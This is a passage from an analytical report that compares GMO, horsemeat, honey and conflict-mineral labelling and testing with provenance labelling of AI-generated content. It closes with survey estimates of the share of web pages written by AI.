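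The lower court has since set a deadline of 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Wiley's *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule*. Zimmerman (2026) reported in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* that the USDA will have to rewrite the standard by then. How many more products will carry the label depends on the minimum the department sets.

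The appeals court also ordered an end to the rules that let companies disclose bioengineered ingredients only through a QR code or a text message. The department's own study had found that shoppers could not easily use digital links in a shop, but the department kept that option and added text messages. Embedded metadata has a similar weakness as a way to inform people.

### Which of these tools AI content has

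Crop labelling has relied on a test for genetically modified material, a tolerance for accidental mixing, and a separate supply chain that somebody pays for. Synthetic text and images have a partial test, hardly any agreed tolerance, and the beginnings of a separate supply chain.

| | What it did for crops | What exists for AI text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Found StarLink and LibertyLink without relying on the paperwork | Watermark detectors for some providers' output; classifiers for the rest |
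| Tolerance | Gave traders a limit they could meet and inspectors a limit they could enforce | No legal limit on unlabelled synthetic content, and no fixed error rate for detectors |
| Separate chain | Kept unmodified grain available to buyers who would pay for it | Signed photographs from some cameras and phones |

The DNA test can detect genetically modified grain even if the farmer lied about it, as long as the tester knows which sequence to look for. Watermark detectors and classifiers are less dependable against someone who lies. Text that has lost its watermark is most like refined oil or category 1 wheat, except that it usually has no invoices either.

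A tolerance would be the easiest of the three to copy. Regulators could set a maximum share of unlabelled synthetic items in a dataset sold as human-made, and let sellers rely on it only if they show they made reasonable efforts to keep such items out. But the share would be hard to measure. An inspector can grind up a sample of grain and measure how much of it is modified, whereas a sample of articles yields only an estimate that depends on the classifier's own errors. The limit would also be of little use to viewers, because a fake picture is entirely fake even if the hundred others in the dataset are real.

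The separate chain may be the most useful precedent. In one respect it is easier to build for content than for grain, because a synthetic picture can't alter a signed photograph stored beside it, whereas pollen from a neighbour's field can contaminate a farmer's maize. A photo agency could keep signed originals, check its contributors and charge customers for the extra work, much as a grain trader does. It would need to check the contributors because a signature doesn't prove that the camera was pointed at a real scene rather than at a screen. Someone who photographs a real flood with an old phone that can't sign pictures would have no such chain to join, so the photograph would go into the unlabelled pool along with the synthetic ones.

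## Horsemeat and honey: what laboratory tests found behind the paperwork

StarLink maize and LibertyLink 601 rice spread mostly by accident, but a trader who sells horse as beef, or syrup as honey, does it for money and falsifies the documents. EU law already required sellers to call both foods by their correct names, so the two frauds show how well a compulsory label works when someone in the supply chain lies. A laboratory can identify horsemeat almost beyond doubt, but often can't prove that honey contains added syrup.

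### Beef rules that stopped at the factory

The EU had unusually strict rules for beef because of BSE, or "mad cow disease". In 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle, and beef sales collapsed across Europe. To win back buyers, the EU adopted a compulsory tracing and labelling system in 2000. Every calf gets a tag in each ear, and any that is traded also gets a passport. Keepers report each animal's movements to a national database. The slaughterhouse gives the meat a reference number that links it to the animal or group of animals it came from. The label on a steak must show this number and the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Minced beef has a simpler label.

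These rules cover raw beef. A company that cooks the beef into a lasagne has to list it as an ingredient, but doesn't have to give the shopper a reference number or a country. The lasagne falls under only the general duty in EU food law, which requires every company to know who supplied it and whom it supplied. Nobody has to keep a record of the whole chain.

### How Romanian horse became French beef

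The best-known consignments began in Romania, where slaughterhouses legally killed horses and sold the meat as horse. Draap Trading, a Cyprus-registered company run by the Dutch trader Jan Fasen, bought the meat and sold it frozen to Spanghero, a meat processor in the south of France. Spanghero supplied Comigel, a French maker of frozen meals, whose factory in Luxembourg made lasagne for brands such as Findus.

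| Company | Where | What the papers called the meat |
|---|---|---|
| Slaughterhouses | Romania | Horse |
| Draap Trading | Registered in Cyprus | Horse |
| Spanghero | France | Horse on arrival, beef on departure |
| Comigel's factory | Luxembourg | Beef |
| Findus | Britain, France and Sweden | Beef lasagne |

French investigators concluded in February 2013 that the meat arrived at Spanghero with the customs code for horse and left labelled as beef. Spanghero had bought about 750 tonnes of this meat in six months. More than 500 tonnes went to Comigel, which used it to make some 4.5 million meals for customers in 13 countries.

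Comigel and Findus could both produce an invoice for beef from a known supplier, so the traceability rules worked as written while the fraud went on. The rules became useful once Findus tested its lasagne and found that most samples were at least 60% horse. About a week later, the French government could name the company where the paperwork changed from horse to beef.

### The burger that started it

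The first evidence came from the Food Safety Authority of Ireland, which bought burgers and ready meals from shops in late 2012 to check whether the meat matched the label. Its results, published on 15 January 2013, showed horse DNA in ten of 27 beef burgers and pig DNA in 23. Nine of the ten had only traces of horse, but in one supermarket burger horse made up 29% of the meat. MerrionStreet.ie, the Irish government's news site, later credited the finding in this burger with uncovering a problem across Europe.

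The test checks for a short stretch of DNA that horses have and cattle don't. Enough of it survives mincing and cooking to be detected, unlike the soybean DNA in refined oil. The laboratory needs no information about the supplier.

Companies and authorities elsewhere then ran their own tests. The East Anglian Daily Times reported horsemeat in frozen burgers and lasagne, fresh pasta sauce, restaurant dishes, school lunches and hospital meals. Shops in at least eight countries withdrew millions of products.

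### Two surveys across Europe

In early 2013 the European Commission had member states test products sold as beef, and it repeated the tests a year later. The table combines the Commission's results with those of British food companies, which New Food's *No horse meat found in latest industry and EU testing* reported. The two rows for companies may overlap.

| Who tested | When | Tests | Positive for horse |
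|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities in 27 EU countries | Early 2013 | 4,144 | 193 (4.66%) |
| Food companies in the EU | 2013 | 7,951 | 110 (1.38%) |
| Food companies in the UK | From February 2013 | 50,876 | 47 (0.09%) |
| Authorities in 31 European countries | April to July 2014 | 2,622 | 16 (0.61%) |

The share of positive samples varied widely between countries. French inspectors found horse in 47 of 353 samples in 2013, about 13%, and the Greek rate was 12.5%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Horse meat found in nearly 5% of beef products tested in EU* (2013). Britain, Ireland, Belgium, Malta and Slovakia found none. FoodNavigator's *EU horsemeat testing shows improvement* (2014) reported that the 16 positive samples a year later came from seven countries, including Germany, Spain and Hungary but not France.

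Results for single countries don't mean much, because under the 2014 plan each was to take only 10 to 150 samples. A country that took 10 samples and had the average contamination rate of 2013 would have had a 62% chance of finding no horsemeat. Even Britain's 150 clean samples in 2014 are compatible with horse in up to about 2% of products.

### How much of the fall was due to testing?

The Europe-wide drop from 4.66% to 0.61% is far too large to be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error, the rate was probably between 4.0% and 5.3% in the first survey and between 0.3% and 1.0% in the second. Tonio Borg, then the EU's health commissioner, said in Agro Napló's *A second round of EU-wide test results for horse meat DNA* (2014) that "increased controls to uncover food fraud are having real impact".

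The surveys alone can't establish this. The first took place at the height of the scandal, when warehouses still held meat from traders who had just been exposed. By the second, shops had thrown out the affected products, and Spanghero, which had supplied the meat for millions of meals, had lost its customers. Supermarkets had dropped suppliers and shortened their supply chains. No comparable survey exists from 2012, so nobody knows whether 4.66% was the normal level or a peak.

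Most of these other causes began with a laboratory result, though. Without the Irish survey there would have been no recalls, and Spanghero would probably have kept buying from Draap. It is harder to tell how much the later, repeated tests deterred new fraud. British companies reported no new positives after June 2013, which could mean that testing deterred cheats or that the main ones were already gone.

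Regular testing probably deters this kind of fraud, because tests are cheap and a trader has to cheat many times to earn much. A Commission regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, put the cost of a horse DNA test at €120. Suppose a buyer tests one batch in 50, chosen at random, and a trader sells the buyer 100 batches containing horse. The buyer would pay for about two tests, or €240, and would have an 87% chance of catching the trader. Collecting samples and running a public programme costs more. Even so, the EU's 2013 survey cost only £2.15 million to check beef products across 27 countries and look for a veterinary drug in horse carcasses, according to Food Manufacture's *EC horsemeat tests reveal 5% horse DNA contamination* (2013).

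### Prosecutions and new controls

The courts were much slower than the laboratories. In 2015 a Dutch court sentenced the meat trader Willy Selten to two and a half years in prison for forging documents and selling horse mixed with beef. Two years later a London court jailed Andronicos Sideras, a sausage maker, for four and a half years and his Danish business partner for three and a half. In 2019, more than six years after the Irish survey, a Paris court sentenced Fasen and a former Spanghero director, Jacques Poujol, to two years each, with most of Poujol's sentence suspended.

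Governments also changed how they look for fraud. Food inspection had traditionally focused on safety, and horse is generally safe to eat, so few laboratories had reason to test beef for it. In 2013 the EU set up a Food Fraud Network. According to the European Commission, its national contact points exchange information when official checks suggest that somebody is breaking food law for profit. An EU law on official controls, adopted in 2017, requires authorities to carry out regular unannounced checks for fraud and to consider the cheat's earnings when setting fines.

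The EU did not generally extend the beef label to ready meals, so lasagne can still be sold without stating where its beef came from. The controls improved mainly because more people tested the meat.

### What a species test misses

A DNA test on lasagne can show that it contains horse but not whether the horse was fit to eat. Vets treat horses with phenylbutazone, a painkiller that the EU bans from the food chain, and a horse's passport is supposed to record whether it may be slaughtered for food. Anyone selling an excluded horse for meat therefore has a reason to falsify its identity.

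That fraud is still going on. In September 2026, police and officials in Belgium, France, Ireland and the Netherlands searched 24 places and checked more than 1,000 horses, according to The Brussels Times' *Horses with altered IDs may have entered food chain, Europol reveals* (2026). They suspect that a network used forged passports and altered microchips to resell thousands of horses, some of which may have ended up as food. If this meat were labelled as horse, it would pass every species test.

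Investigators in a related case in Belgium and Italy found forged passports, reused microchips and residues of phenylbutazone. According to Food Safety Magazine's *Operation OPSON XV Seizes €79 Million in Fraudulent Food Products* (2026), the operation found that fraud in the horsemeat trade fell from about 30% to 5% over the past decade. The article gives no method for either figure, and forgers hide their work, so the numbers deserve some caution.

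Other kinds of meat substitution also persist. Whitworth (2026), in *FSA survey reveals authenticity and allergen problems*, reports on 845 foods that Britain's Food Standards Agency collected from shops in 2025. Meat substitution was among the main findings. Overall, 28% of the foods were unsatisfactory, but that figure includes unrelated problems such as glycerol in slush drinks, so it is not a rate of mislabelled meat.

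### Why syrup is hard to find in honey

EU law defines honey as something bees make from nectar or plant secretions, and bans adding anything to it. Honey consists mostly of fructose and glucose, as do many cheap syrups, so finding these sugars in honey doesn't show whether someone added syrup.

*EU Coordinated action to deter certain fraudulent practices in the honey sector* (Ždiniaková, Lörchner and colleagues, 2023) gives an average price of €2.32 a kilogram for imported honey in 2021 and €0.40 to €0.60 for rice syrup. If a trader replaces 30% of the honey with syrup at €0.50, the mixture costs about €1.77 a kilogram to make. The saving on a 20-tonne container is nearly €11,000.

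The composition rules for honey don't prevent adulteration with syrup. Blossom honey must contain at least 60 grams of fructose and glucose combined per 100 grams, and normally no more than 5 grams of sucrose, but a suitable syrup can meet both limits.

For years the standard test for added syrup in honey measured carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon. Maize and sugarcane absorb carbon differently from most of the flowers that bees visit, and contain slightly more carbon-13 as a result. Honey diluted with maize syrup therefore has too much of it. Rice, wheat and sugar beet absorb carbon the same way as most flowers, so syrup made from them hardly changes the result.

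Fraudsters adapted to the old test. When Ždiniaková and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran it on imported honey, it was not effective at finding the suspicious samples. They concluded that syrups made from rice, wheat and beet had replaced those made from maize and sugarcane. Even the more advanced carbon tests planned for the project could detect these newer syrups only when they made up more than 10% of the honey, compared with about 1% for maize or cane syrup.

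Some newer methods look for by-products of syrup making, such as the longer sugar chains that usually remain after factories break rice starch into small sugars. Others look for particular substances, such as the sugar mannose, that are common in syrups but shouldn't be in honey. A manufacturer who learns which substance a test looks for can try to filter it out or choose a different process.

### The "From the Hives" results

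Between late 2021 and February 2022, authorities in 15 EU countries, Norway and Switzerland took random samples from 320 consignments of imported honey in an action called "From the Hives". The Joint Research Centre classed 147 samples, or 46%, as suspicious, meaning that at least one of several tests pointed to added syrup.

| Exporting country | Samples | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| China | 89 | 66 (74%) |
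| Turkey | 15 | 14 (93%) |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| All others | 206 | 57 (28%) |

The British result is the most interesting for a study of labels, because Britain is not a large honey exporter. The available records suggest that British companies processed honey from other countries and then sent it on to the EU. Ten samples are few, and they do not show whether somebody added syrup in Britain or earlier. But a buyer who looked only at the last country on the documents would have been wrong about where the honey, or the syrup, came from.

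The European Commission's *Questions and answers surrounding Honey adulteration* (2023) reports that 63 of the 95 importers in the sample had brought in at least one suspicious consignment.

By March 2023 authorities had investigated 44 companies and punished only seven for adulterating honey with syrup. National laboratories mostly used official methods that are poor at detecting newer syrups, so they often could not confirm suspected adulteration. Investigators made more progress by inspecting premises and examining documents, computers and phones.

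Those searches found that exporters and importers had worked together, regularly sending their mixtures to accredited laboratories before shipping and adjusting the amount of syrup until the honey passed. They used the same kind of test as the inspectors and could repeat it as often as they liked. Providers of AI watermarks restrict access to their detectors because they fear that people would likewise keep altering content until it passed. Some honey traders had also forged origin documents, and investigators were looking into the removal of pollen, which can show where honey comes from.

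### Is half of imported honey fake?

*One in two batches of honey imported into the EU* (2023), by the campaign group foodwatch, stated that 46% of the batches "were not really honey". Ždiniaková and colleagues had made a weaker claim. Their tests detected a marker but did not measure how much syrup was present, and they warned against applying the percentage to other periods.

The main objection, which British honey packers also raised, is that laboratories had not validated the methods. The Joint Research Centre is accredited for some of its work but not for these tests, and it accepted that authorities might need to retest before acting against anyone. A marker can also come from carelessness rather than fraud. Beekeepers feed syrup to bees in winter, and some of it can remain in the comb and get into the next harvest, which breaks EU rules.

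False positives are probably a small problem for the carbon tests. The limits came from 451 genuine honeys and were wide enough that 99.7% should pass any one comparison. With ten comparisons, at most about 3% of genuine honey should fail any of them, provided it resembles those 451 samples. Ždiniaková and colleagues also widened the limits to allow for measurement error. But they do not report a false-positive rate for long sugar chains and mannose, the markers that most often flagged honey as suspect.

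About 65 of the 320 samples, or 44% of the suspicious ones, had more than one marker. Counting only these would lower the rate from 46% to around 20%, which is closer to the 14% that failed in an earlier EU programme. That programme covered 2,264 samples between 2015 and 2017, according to the European Commission's *Frequency of honey adulteration*. It used weaker methods and included European honey, so the rise from 14% to 46% is not evidence that fraud tripled.

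The true rate could also be higher than 46%, because the tests can miss small amounts of syrup. If they caught 80% of adulterated honey and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine honey, about 55% of the consignments would have contained syrup. If they caught 90% but wrongly flagged 25%, the figure would be 32%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. The evidence from phones and computers makes it unlikely that laboratory error explains most of the suspicious results, but the tests don't establish that nearly half of the honey was fake.

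A company accused of selling horse as beef can have the sample retested and will get the same answer, but a honey importer can correctly point out that the test used on its honey has no official status. The European Commission gave the lack of a validated method as one reason for not banning suspicious imports.

### New country labels without a new test

The EU responded with a more detailed label. Before June 2026, a mix of honey from several countries could be labelled "blend of EU and non-EU honeys", a phrase that covers every country in the world. The European Commission estimated that about 80% of the honey in shops was blended. In 2023 it said that it could not add test methods to the honey directive until experts had validated them, but that it could give shoppers better information about origin in the meantime.

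The revised directive, adopted in 2024, requires packers to list each country in a blend with its percentage, from the largest share to the smallest. If a blend comes from more than four countries, member states may let packers give percentages for only the four largest shares, as long as those make up more than half of the honey. Packers calculate the percentages from their own traceability documents, and the directive allows each one to be off by up to 5%.

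The rules have applied since 14 June 2026. B.T.'s *Nye EU-regler skal vise hvor honningen kommer fra* (2026) reported from Denmark that jars that reached the market earlier may keep their old labels. Honey keeps for years, so shops will sell jars with old and new labels for some time.

The new labels already give shoppers information they could not get before. Boyne Valley packs a blend called "Pure & Natural" in County Louth, Ireland. The Irish Times' *Irish honey, Chinese bees* (2026) reported in August that the honey in it comes entirely from China, Spain and Argentina. Nothing suggests that this honey is adulterated or that the old label was illegal, but an honest label helps buyers who want Irish honey avoid choosing this blend by mistake.

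The directive should also make it harder to conceal where honey comes from by naming a country that only processed it. The label on a blend packed in Britain must now name the countries where beekeepers harvested the honey. But the percentages are accurate only if the documents are, and investigators had already found forged ones. Even a jar that correctly lists 40% Ukraine, 35% Argentina and 25% Spain could be one-fifth syrup, if every supplier had diluted its honey to that degree.

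The EU has also tightened its import rules, and under the revised directive the European Commission is to work on common test methods. Better tests can catch some fraud. The Brussels Times' *Europol disrupts organised crime groups in €79m food fraud crackdown* (2026) reported that Canadian authorities seized more than 10 tonnes of honey after a test that compares a sample's overall molecular profile with that of genuine honey. That test could stop working within five years if syrup makers learn enough about it.

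### What a clean result means

A DNA test for horsemeat that worked in 2013 still works today because traders can't change a horse's DNA to match a cow's. They could switch to another cheap meat, such as goat, but there are few farm species and a laboratory can test for all of them. So when thousands of samples come back clean, there is probably less horse in the beef. Testing made the word "beef" on a lasagne more reliable, although the label had hardly changed.

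The old carbon test for honey stopped finding much because traders had switched from maize and cane syrup to syrups it couldn't detect. An inspector who relied on it would have seen the failure rate fall and might have reported a success. Similarly, if a classifier for AI text starts to flag fewer articles after a new model comes out, there may be less AI text or the classifier may be missing more of it.

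## Tagged minerals in Central Africa

The new honey labels depend on documents that some traders have already forged. For tin, tantalum and tungsten from Central Africa, the industry also puts a numbered tag on every bag of ore. The tag is supposed to show buyers abroad that no armed group profited from the mine. Smugglers have repeatedly obtained genuine tags for ore that didn't qualify for them.

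### Two laws on conflict minerals

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have long raised money by controlling mines, charging miners for access and taxing traders at roadblocks. The mines produce coltan, cassiterite and wolframite, which contain tantalum, tin and tungsten. Manufacturers use tantalum in the capacitors of phones and computers. About 60% of the world's tantalum came from Congo and Rwanda in 2024, according to US Geological Survey figures cited by Swissinfo.

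In 2010 the US Congress tried to reduce this income through section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The section required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to make companies disclose their use of these three metals and gold. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last of a series of reviews by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the rule works. A company that files reports with the SEC must check whether its products need any of the four metals and ask where they came from. If the metals may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, the company must investigate its supply chain and report the results. The rule doesn't ban any mineral, and a company can comply by reporting that it could not find out where its metals came from.

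The original rule also made companies identify products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2014 a federal appeals court held that this violated their freedom of speech. A company can still call a product "DRC conflict free" if it pays for an independent audit, but none of the 100 companies in GAO's sample of 2023 filings did so. In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the investigation of their supply chains. That position still applied when the 2026 filings came due, according to Mondaq's *Conflict minerals disclosures due June 1, 2026*.

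The EU's Regulation 2017/821, which took effect in January 2021, applies to companies that import the ores and metals. They must follow Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) guidance, which includes independent audits of smelters. A company that imports finished phones has no duty under the regulation.

### From the mine to the smelter

Neither law requires tags. Metal traders and smelters helped create the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI) around 2010 to give buyers the evidence they needed. Its users include Apple, Intel and Tesla, according to Global Trade Review's *Conflict minerals due diligence scheme failing in Africa, group warns*.

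A bag of coltan is supposed to travel like this:

1. At an approved mine, a government agent weighs the bag, closes it with a numbered tag and writes the number, weight and mine in a logbook.
2. A trader buys the bag and may clean the ore or combine it with other ore. An agent puts a second numbered tag on the new bag and records which mine tags it replaces.
3. ITSCI collects the logs and looks for problems, such as a mine that reports more ore than its workers could plausibly dig.
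4. An exporter assembles a shipment, has a laboratory measure its metal content and sends the tag numbers along with it.
5. The smelter keeps these records for an auditor, who checks whether its purchasing meets an industry standard. Phone and car makers then look for the smelter on a list of those that passed.

The smelter melts ore from many mines together, so nobody can trace a particular bag past that point. Everything a phone maker knows about the mine therefore depends on the first four steps.

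### How smuggled ore gets a valid tag

An agent who attaches a tag at the mine can see where the ore came from, but anyone further along the supply chain has to trust the tag and the log. Suppose a Rwandan mine digs one tonne a month but receives enough tags for three. Someone can put the spare tags on two tonnes of smuggled ore, and the logbook will show that the mine produced three tonnes. Because the tag numbers are genuine and the weights match the log, an inspector would have to visit the mine and notice how little work was going on there to discover the fraud.

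In *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), by the campaign group Global Witness, four traders describe even simpler ways of getting ITSCI tags for the smuggled Congolese coltan they sell to the scheme's members. One says that the exporter brings the tags, "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". Another says that he calls the Rwandan mining authorities, who bring as many tags as he needs. A third says that he picks up his tags at a town on the Congolese side of the border. Only Rwandan officials are supposed to attach tags in Rwanda, but in at least two cases the buyers did it themselves.

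These are mostly anonymous accounts from people who earn their living illegally, but other investigators have also found the practice, and it predates the present war. GAO notes that the UN Group of Experts on Congo, which investigates breaches of UN sanctions, has reported smugglers using the schemes' documents to bring illicit ore into the official supply chain. Global Witness' *ITSCI is Unwilling to Address Failures of its Due Diligence Scheme* (2022) states that in early 2021, about 90% of the tagged minerals in one major mining area of South Kivu, a Congolese province, and about 80% in another came from illicit sources.

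If people can move a tag from one bag to another, it doesn't prove where the ore inside came from. Unsigned metadata has the same weakness, because it is stored alongside the content and anyone can copy it to another picture.

### Rubaya's coltan crosses the border

The mines around Rubaya, in the Congolese province of North Kivu, supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. Several armed groups fought over them in 2023, and tagging there stopped at the end of that year. In April 2024 the M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda's army, captured the mines. Buyers who follow the OECD's guidance must avoid this ore, so the easiest way to sell it is to make it look Rwandan.

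Traders pay the M23 $4 a kilo and the Rwandan government $3, according to Global Witness, and show the rebels' receipt at roadblocks and the border. UN experts estimated that the M23 earned $800,000 a month by taxing the production and trade of Rubaya's coltan. Since the rebels took the border city of Goma in January 2025, much of the ore has crossed there in front of Rwandan officials. Traders usually take it to Kigali, the Rwandan capital, and often mix it with local ore.

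The UN experts put the flow at more than 120 tonnes a month between May and October 2024, or over 720 tonnes in total. Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025) gives a much lower figure from the same experts, at least 150 tonnes for 2024. Both can be correct because the lower figure is a minimum, but the gap shows how uncertain the tonnages are. Global Witness puts the total for the first year at 1,400 tonnes or more. *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says* reports that 195 tonnes crossed the border in the last week of March 2025.

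The M23 has since gained more mines. The UN Group of Experts on the DRC found in its *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025) that the M23 controlled nearly half of South Kivu's cassiterite and coltan production and more than two thirds of its wolframite. In September 2026 Amnesty International said the plunder of Congo's gold and coltan by the M23 and Rwanda may amount to the war crime of pillage, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). In *Violence for Sale*, Behalal (2026) calls coltan Rwanda's "de facto reward" in the conflict.

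Official figures also suggest that Rwanda exports ore it did not mine. A government agency has declared that the country produces 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of the three ores a year, but the central bank recorded exports of 13,295 tonnes in 2025. The UN experts say Rwanda's own statistics institute contradicts the agency's claim. Legal imports or old stocks might explain part of the gap between declared production and exports, but outsiders can't check because Rwanda doesn't publish production figures for each mine.

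### What ITSCI says

ITSCI replied in 2026 that critics were blaming it for ore it had never tagged. Its tags covered only about half of Rwanda's official exports of the three ores in 2025. The tonnage it tagged fell 11% that year, while official exports rose by a third.

ITSCI also published the yearly changes for tantalum ore, in tonnes and as percentages, from which the approximate totals follow:

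| Tantalum ore from Rwanda | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exports with ITSCI tags | 2,400 tonnes | 2,100 tonnes |
| Official exports | 2,400 tonnes | 2,600 tonnes |
| Imports that other countries reported | 3,000 tonnes | 3,300 tonnes |

The figures support ITSCI's claim that the growth in 2025 happened outside its scheme. They support ITSCI much less for 2024, when nearly all official exports of tantalum ore had its tags. Any Congolese coltan among those exports must therefore have been tagged. Any other Congolese coltan must have left Rwanda without appearing in the export figures, which would help explain why other countries reported importing about 600 tonnes more than Rwanda reported exporting.

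ITSCI doubts the UN estimate of 120 tonnes a month. At that rate, about 960 tonnes would have entered Rwanda between May and December 2024, but tagged exports for the whole year rose by only 300 tonnes. Global Witness answers that smuggling was already high before the M23 took the mines, so the new smuggled ore may have replaced ore that was smuggled before. Records from each mine could help settle the dispute, and ITSCI considers them better evidence than national totals, but it refused to give them to Global Witness, citing confidentiality.

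The scheme does act on some warnings. It recorded 70 incidents in 2025 involving implausible quantities or misused tags, and it has suspended six exporters since 2024. Two of them returned, one after three months and the other within days.

An exporter that loses its ITSCI tags can also apply to another scheme. One company began working with a rival, Better Mining, the same month ITSCI suspended it. After another company was suspended and stopped exporting, a new company with the same address started selling to three of the old company's customers. Better Mining denies having tagged ore from conflict areas and says Global Witness has not shown that any entered its system. Better Mining doesn't publish the names of its members or the risks it finds, so outsiders can't easily check its denial.

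### A test that Rwanda refused

Coltan's chemical make-up gives some evidence of where it was mined. German scientists developed a test, the analytical fingerprint, that compares a sample with ore from known mines. Global Witness reports that Rwanda repeatedly refused to use the test and questioned its reliability, although specialists broadly accept it as precise. Rwanda taxes coltan exports at 5%, and coltan is its second-largest export earner after gold, so its government has little financial reason to check the ore's origin.

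Exporters usually have a laboratory measure how much tantalum their ore contains, and the results can raise suspicion. Global Witness saw a sample from one such laboratory rated at over 41%, much more than Rwandan coltan typically contains. The laboratory declined to comment.

A chemical test, like the DNA test for horsemeat, does not depend on the seller's honesty. But it works less well on mixed ore, and it can't show whether rebels taxed a bag on its way from the mine.

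### How many companies know where their metals come from

GAO reviewed the American filings regularly until 2024. For its last review, it drew a random sample of 100 from the 1,017 filings made in 2023. After a preliminary inquiry, 63% of companies reached some conclusion about where their metals came from, often only that they might have come from Congo or its neighbours. Nearly all then investigated further, and 62% of those concluded they could not determine the origin.

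The next table adds results from GAO (2016), GAO's review of the 2020 filings, and an earlier edition of GAO's *Conflict Minerals* that covers 2022.

| Filings made in | Companies filing | Preliminary answer about origin | Could not determine origin after investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,283 | 49% | 67% |
| 2020 | 1,057 | 58% | 44% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 51% | 53% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 63% | 62% |

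Each percentage could be off by about ten points because the samples are small. The difference between 67% and 62% could easily be due to chance, so the figures don't clearly show that companies knew more after eight years. The lower figure for 2020 probably reflects a real but temporary improvement.

Companies have made a little more progress on the law's main question, whether their minerals financed armed groups. In 2015, about 3% of those that investigated could answer it. By 2023, 15% could, and all of them said that no armed group had benefited.

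GAO counted whether companies gave an answer, not whether it was right, so a company that relied on a laundered tag would count as one that knew. Many of the others had trouble getting any reliable information, since a manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers, many steps away from the mine. Of the companies that surveyed their suppliers, 42% did not get replies from all of them.

### Side effects in the mining areas

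The American law was meant to weaken armed groups, but GAO found no evidence that it had reduced violence in eastern Congo. GAO's statistical analysis compared the areas most exposed to the law with other areas, before and after July 2010. In the average exposed territory with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month rose by 43% to 95% over its earlier level. Gold is easier to smuggle and harder to trace than the other three metals, so armed groups may have moved to gold-mining areas, where the new rules had less effect.

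GAO cites other researchers who found similar effects. Jeffrey Bloem concluded in 2023 that the law had roughly doubled the probability of conflict through 2016. Employment at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in his data fell by 42% to 51%, which may have made it easier for armed groups to recruit. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim found that looting and violence against civilians increased in the law's first years, perhaps because armed groups that had lost income from mines robbed villagers instead.

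The law's effects are hard to separate from those of a mining ban that the Congolese president imposed in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. GAO and several of these researchers used the ban to help define the most exposed areas. The SEC also disputed some of GAO's methods, though GAO says the adjustments it made in response did not materially change its findings.

There were benefits too. Bok Baik and colleagues found in 2024 that after companies began filing reports, conflict became less likely in areas with a typical number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines but more likely around gold mines. A 2020 study found that households near traced mines reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers but did not feel safer. The evidence is more consistent with violence moving from traced mines to gold mines than with an overall decline.

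### Smelters as a choke point

The best argument for the system is that a limited number of smelters, which GAO calls a "choke point", process these ores for the whole world. A phone maker can't inspect thousands of small mines, but an auditor can visit the smelters, much as a regulator can concentrate on a few large AI providers. In 2023 an estimated 79% of companies used information from smelter audits, and one reported dropping every smelter that did not meet the standard. The trade is also concentrated before the ore reaches the smelters. Seven companies exported almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025.

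The audits still failed to detect Rubaya's coltan in the smelters' supply chains, according to Global Witness. Auditors examine how a smelter manages its purchases and keeps its records. If a shipment arrives with Rwandan papers and valid tags, the smelter can follow every procedure yet buy ore that financed the M23. Some audit programmes also do not disclose which countries a smelter buys from, because smelters consider this commercially sensitive, so a phone maker may not learn that its tantalum came through Rwanda.

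Smelters could test the ore as well as check its papers, and theirs is the last chance to do so before it is melted and mixed. Rwanda can refuse the analytical fingerprint at home, but it can't stop a smelter in China or Kazakhstan from testing what arrives. The laboratory would need reference samples from Rwandan mines, which Rwanda might withhold, and smelters would have to pay for tests that could lose them a supplier. They have little reason to do so while their customers accept tags and a clean audit.

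## Whether labels can keep training data clean

A company that trains AI models mixes material from millions of sources. Nobody can remove the synthetic part after training, so the company has to do any sorting beforehand.

### How much of the web AI has written

In August 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American research institute, estimated how much web text comes from AI. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web, the latest from July 2026. The snapshots come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of public pages about once a month and supplies much of the text used to train language models.

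The team ran the pages through Open Pangram, a free classifier, and found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10% of the July pages. The share was 35% among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, so the 35% figure is based on at most about 1,500 July pages. Dated pages may not be typical of the rest.

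In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also arrived at about 35%, but as the share of newly published websites that were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The share was practically zero before ChatGPT. They sampled the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, using the oldest saved copy of each page. They ran Pangram's commercial classifier on each page's longest paragraph, provided it was in English and had at least 100 words.

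Both classifiers come from the same company and may make the same mistakes, so the match between the two figures is weaker confirmation than it looks. Neither team used labels. Dolezal and colleagues relied on a classifier because their texts had no watermarks they could check.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues report a much higher total in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (October 2026). They analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimated that 24% of pages with enough text to test contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They used Open Pangram too, but corrected for its errors. They measured false alarms by running it on pages from before 2022, when nearly every flag had to be wrong, and misses by running it on text known to come from AI.

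| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
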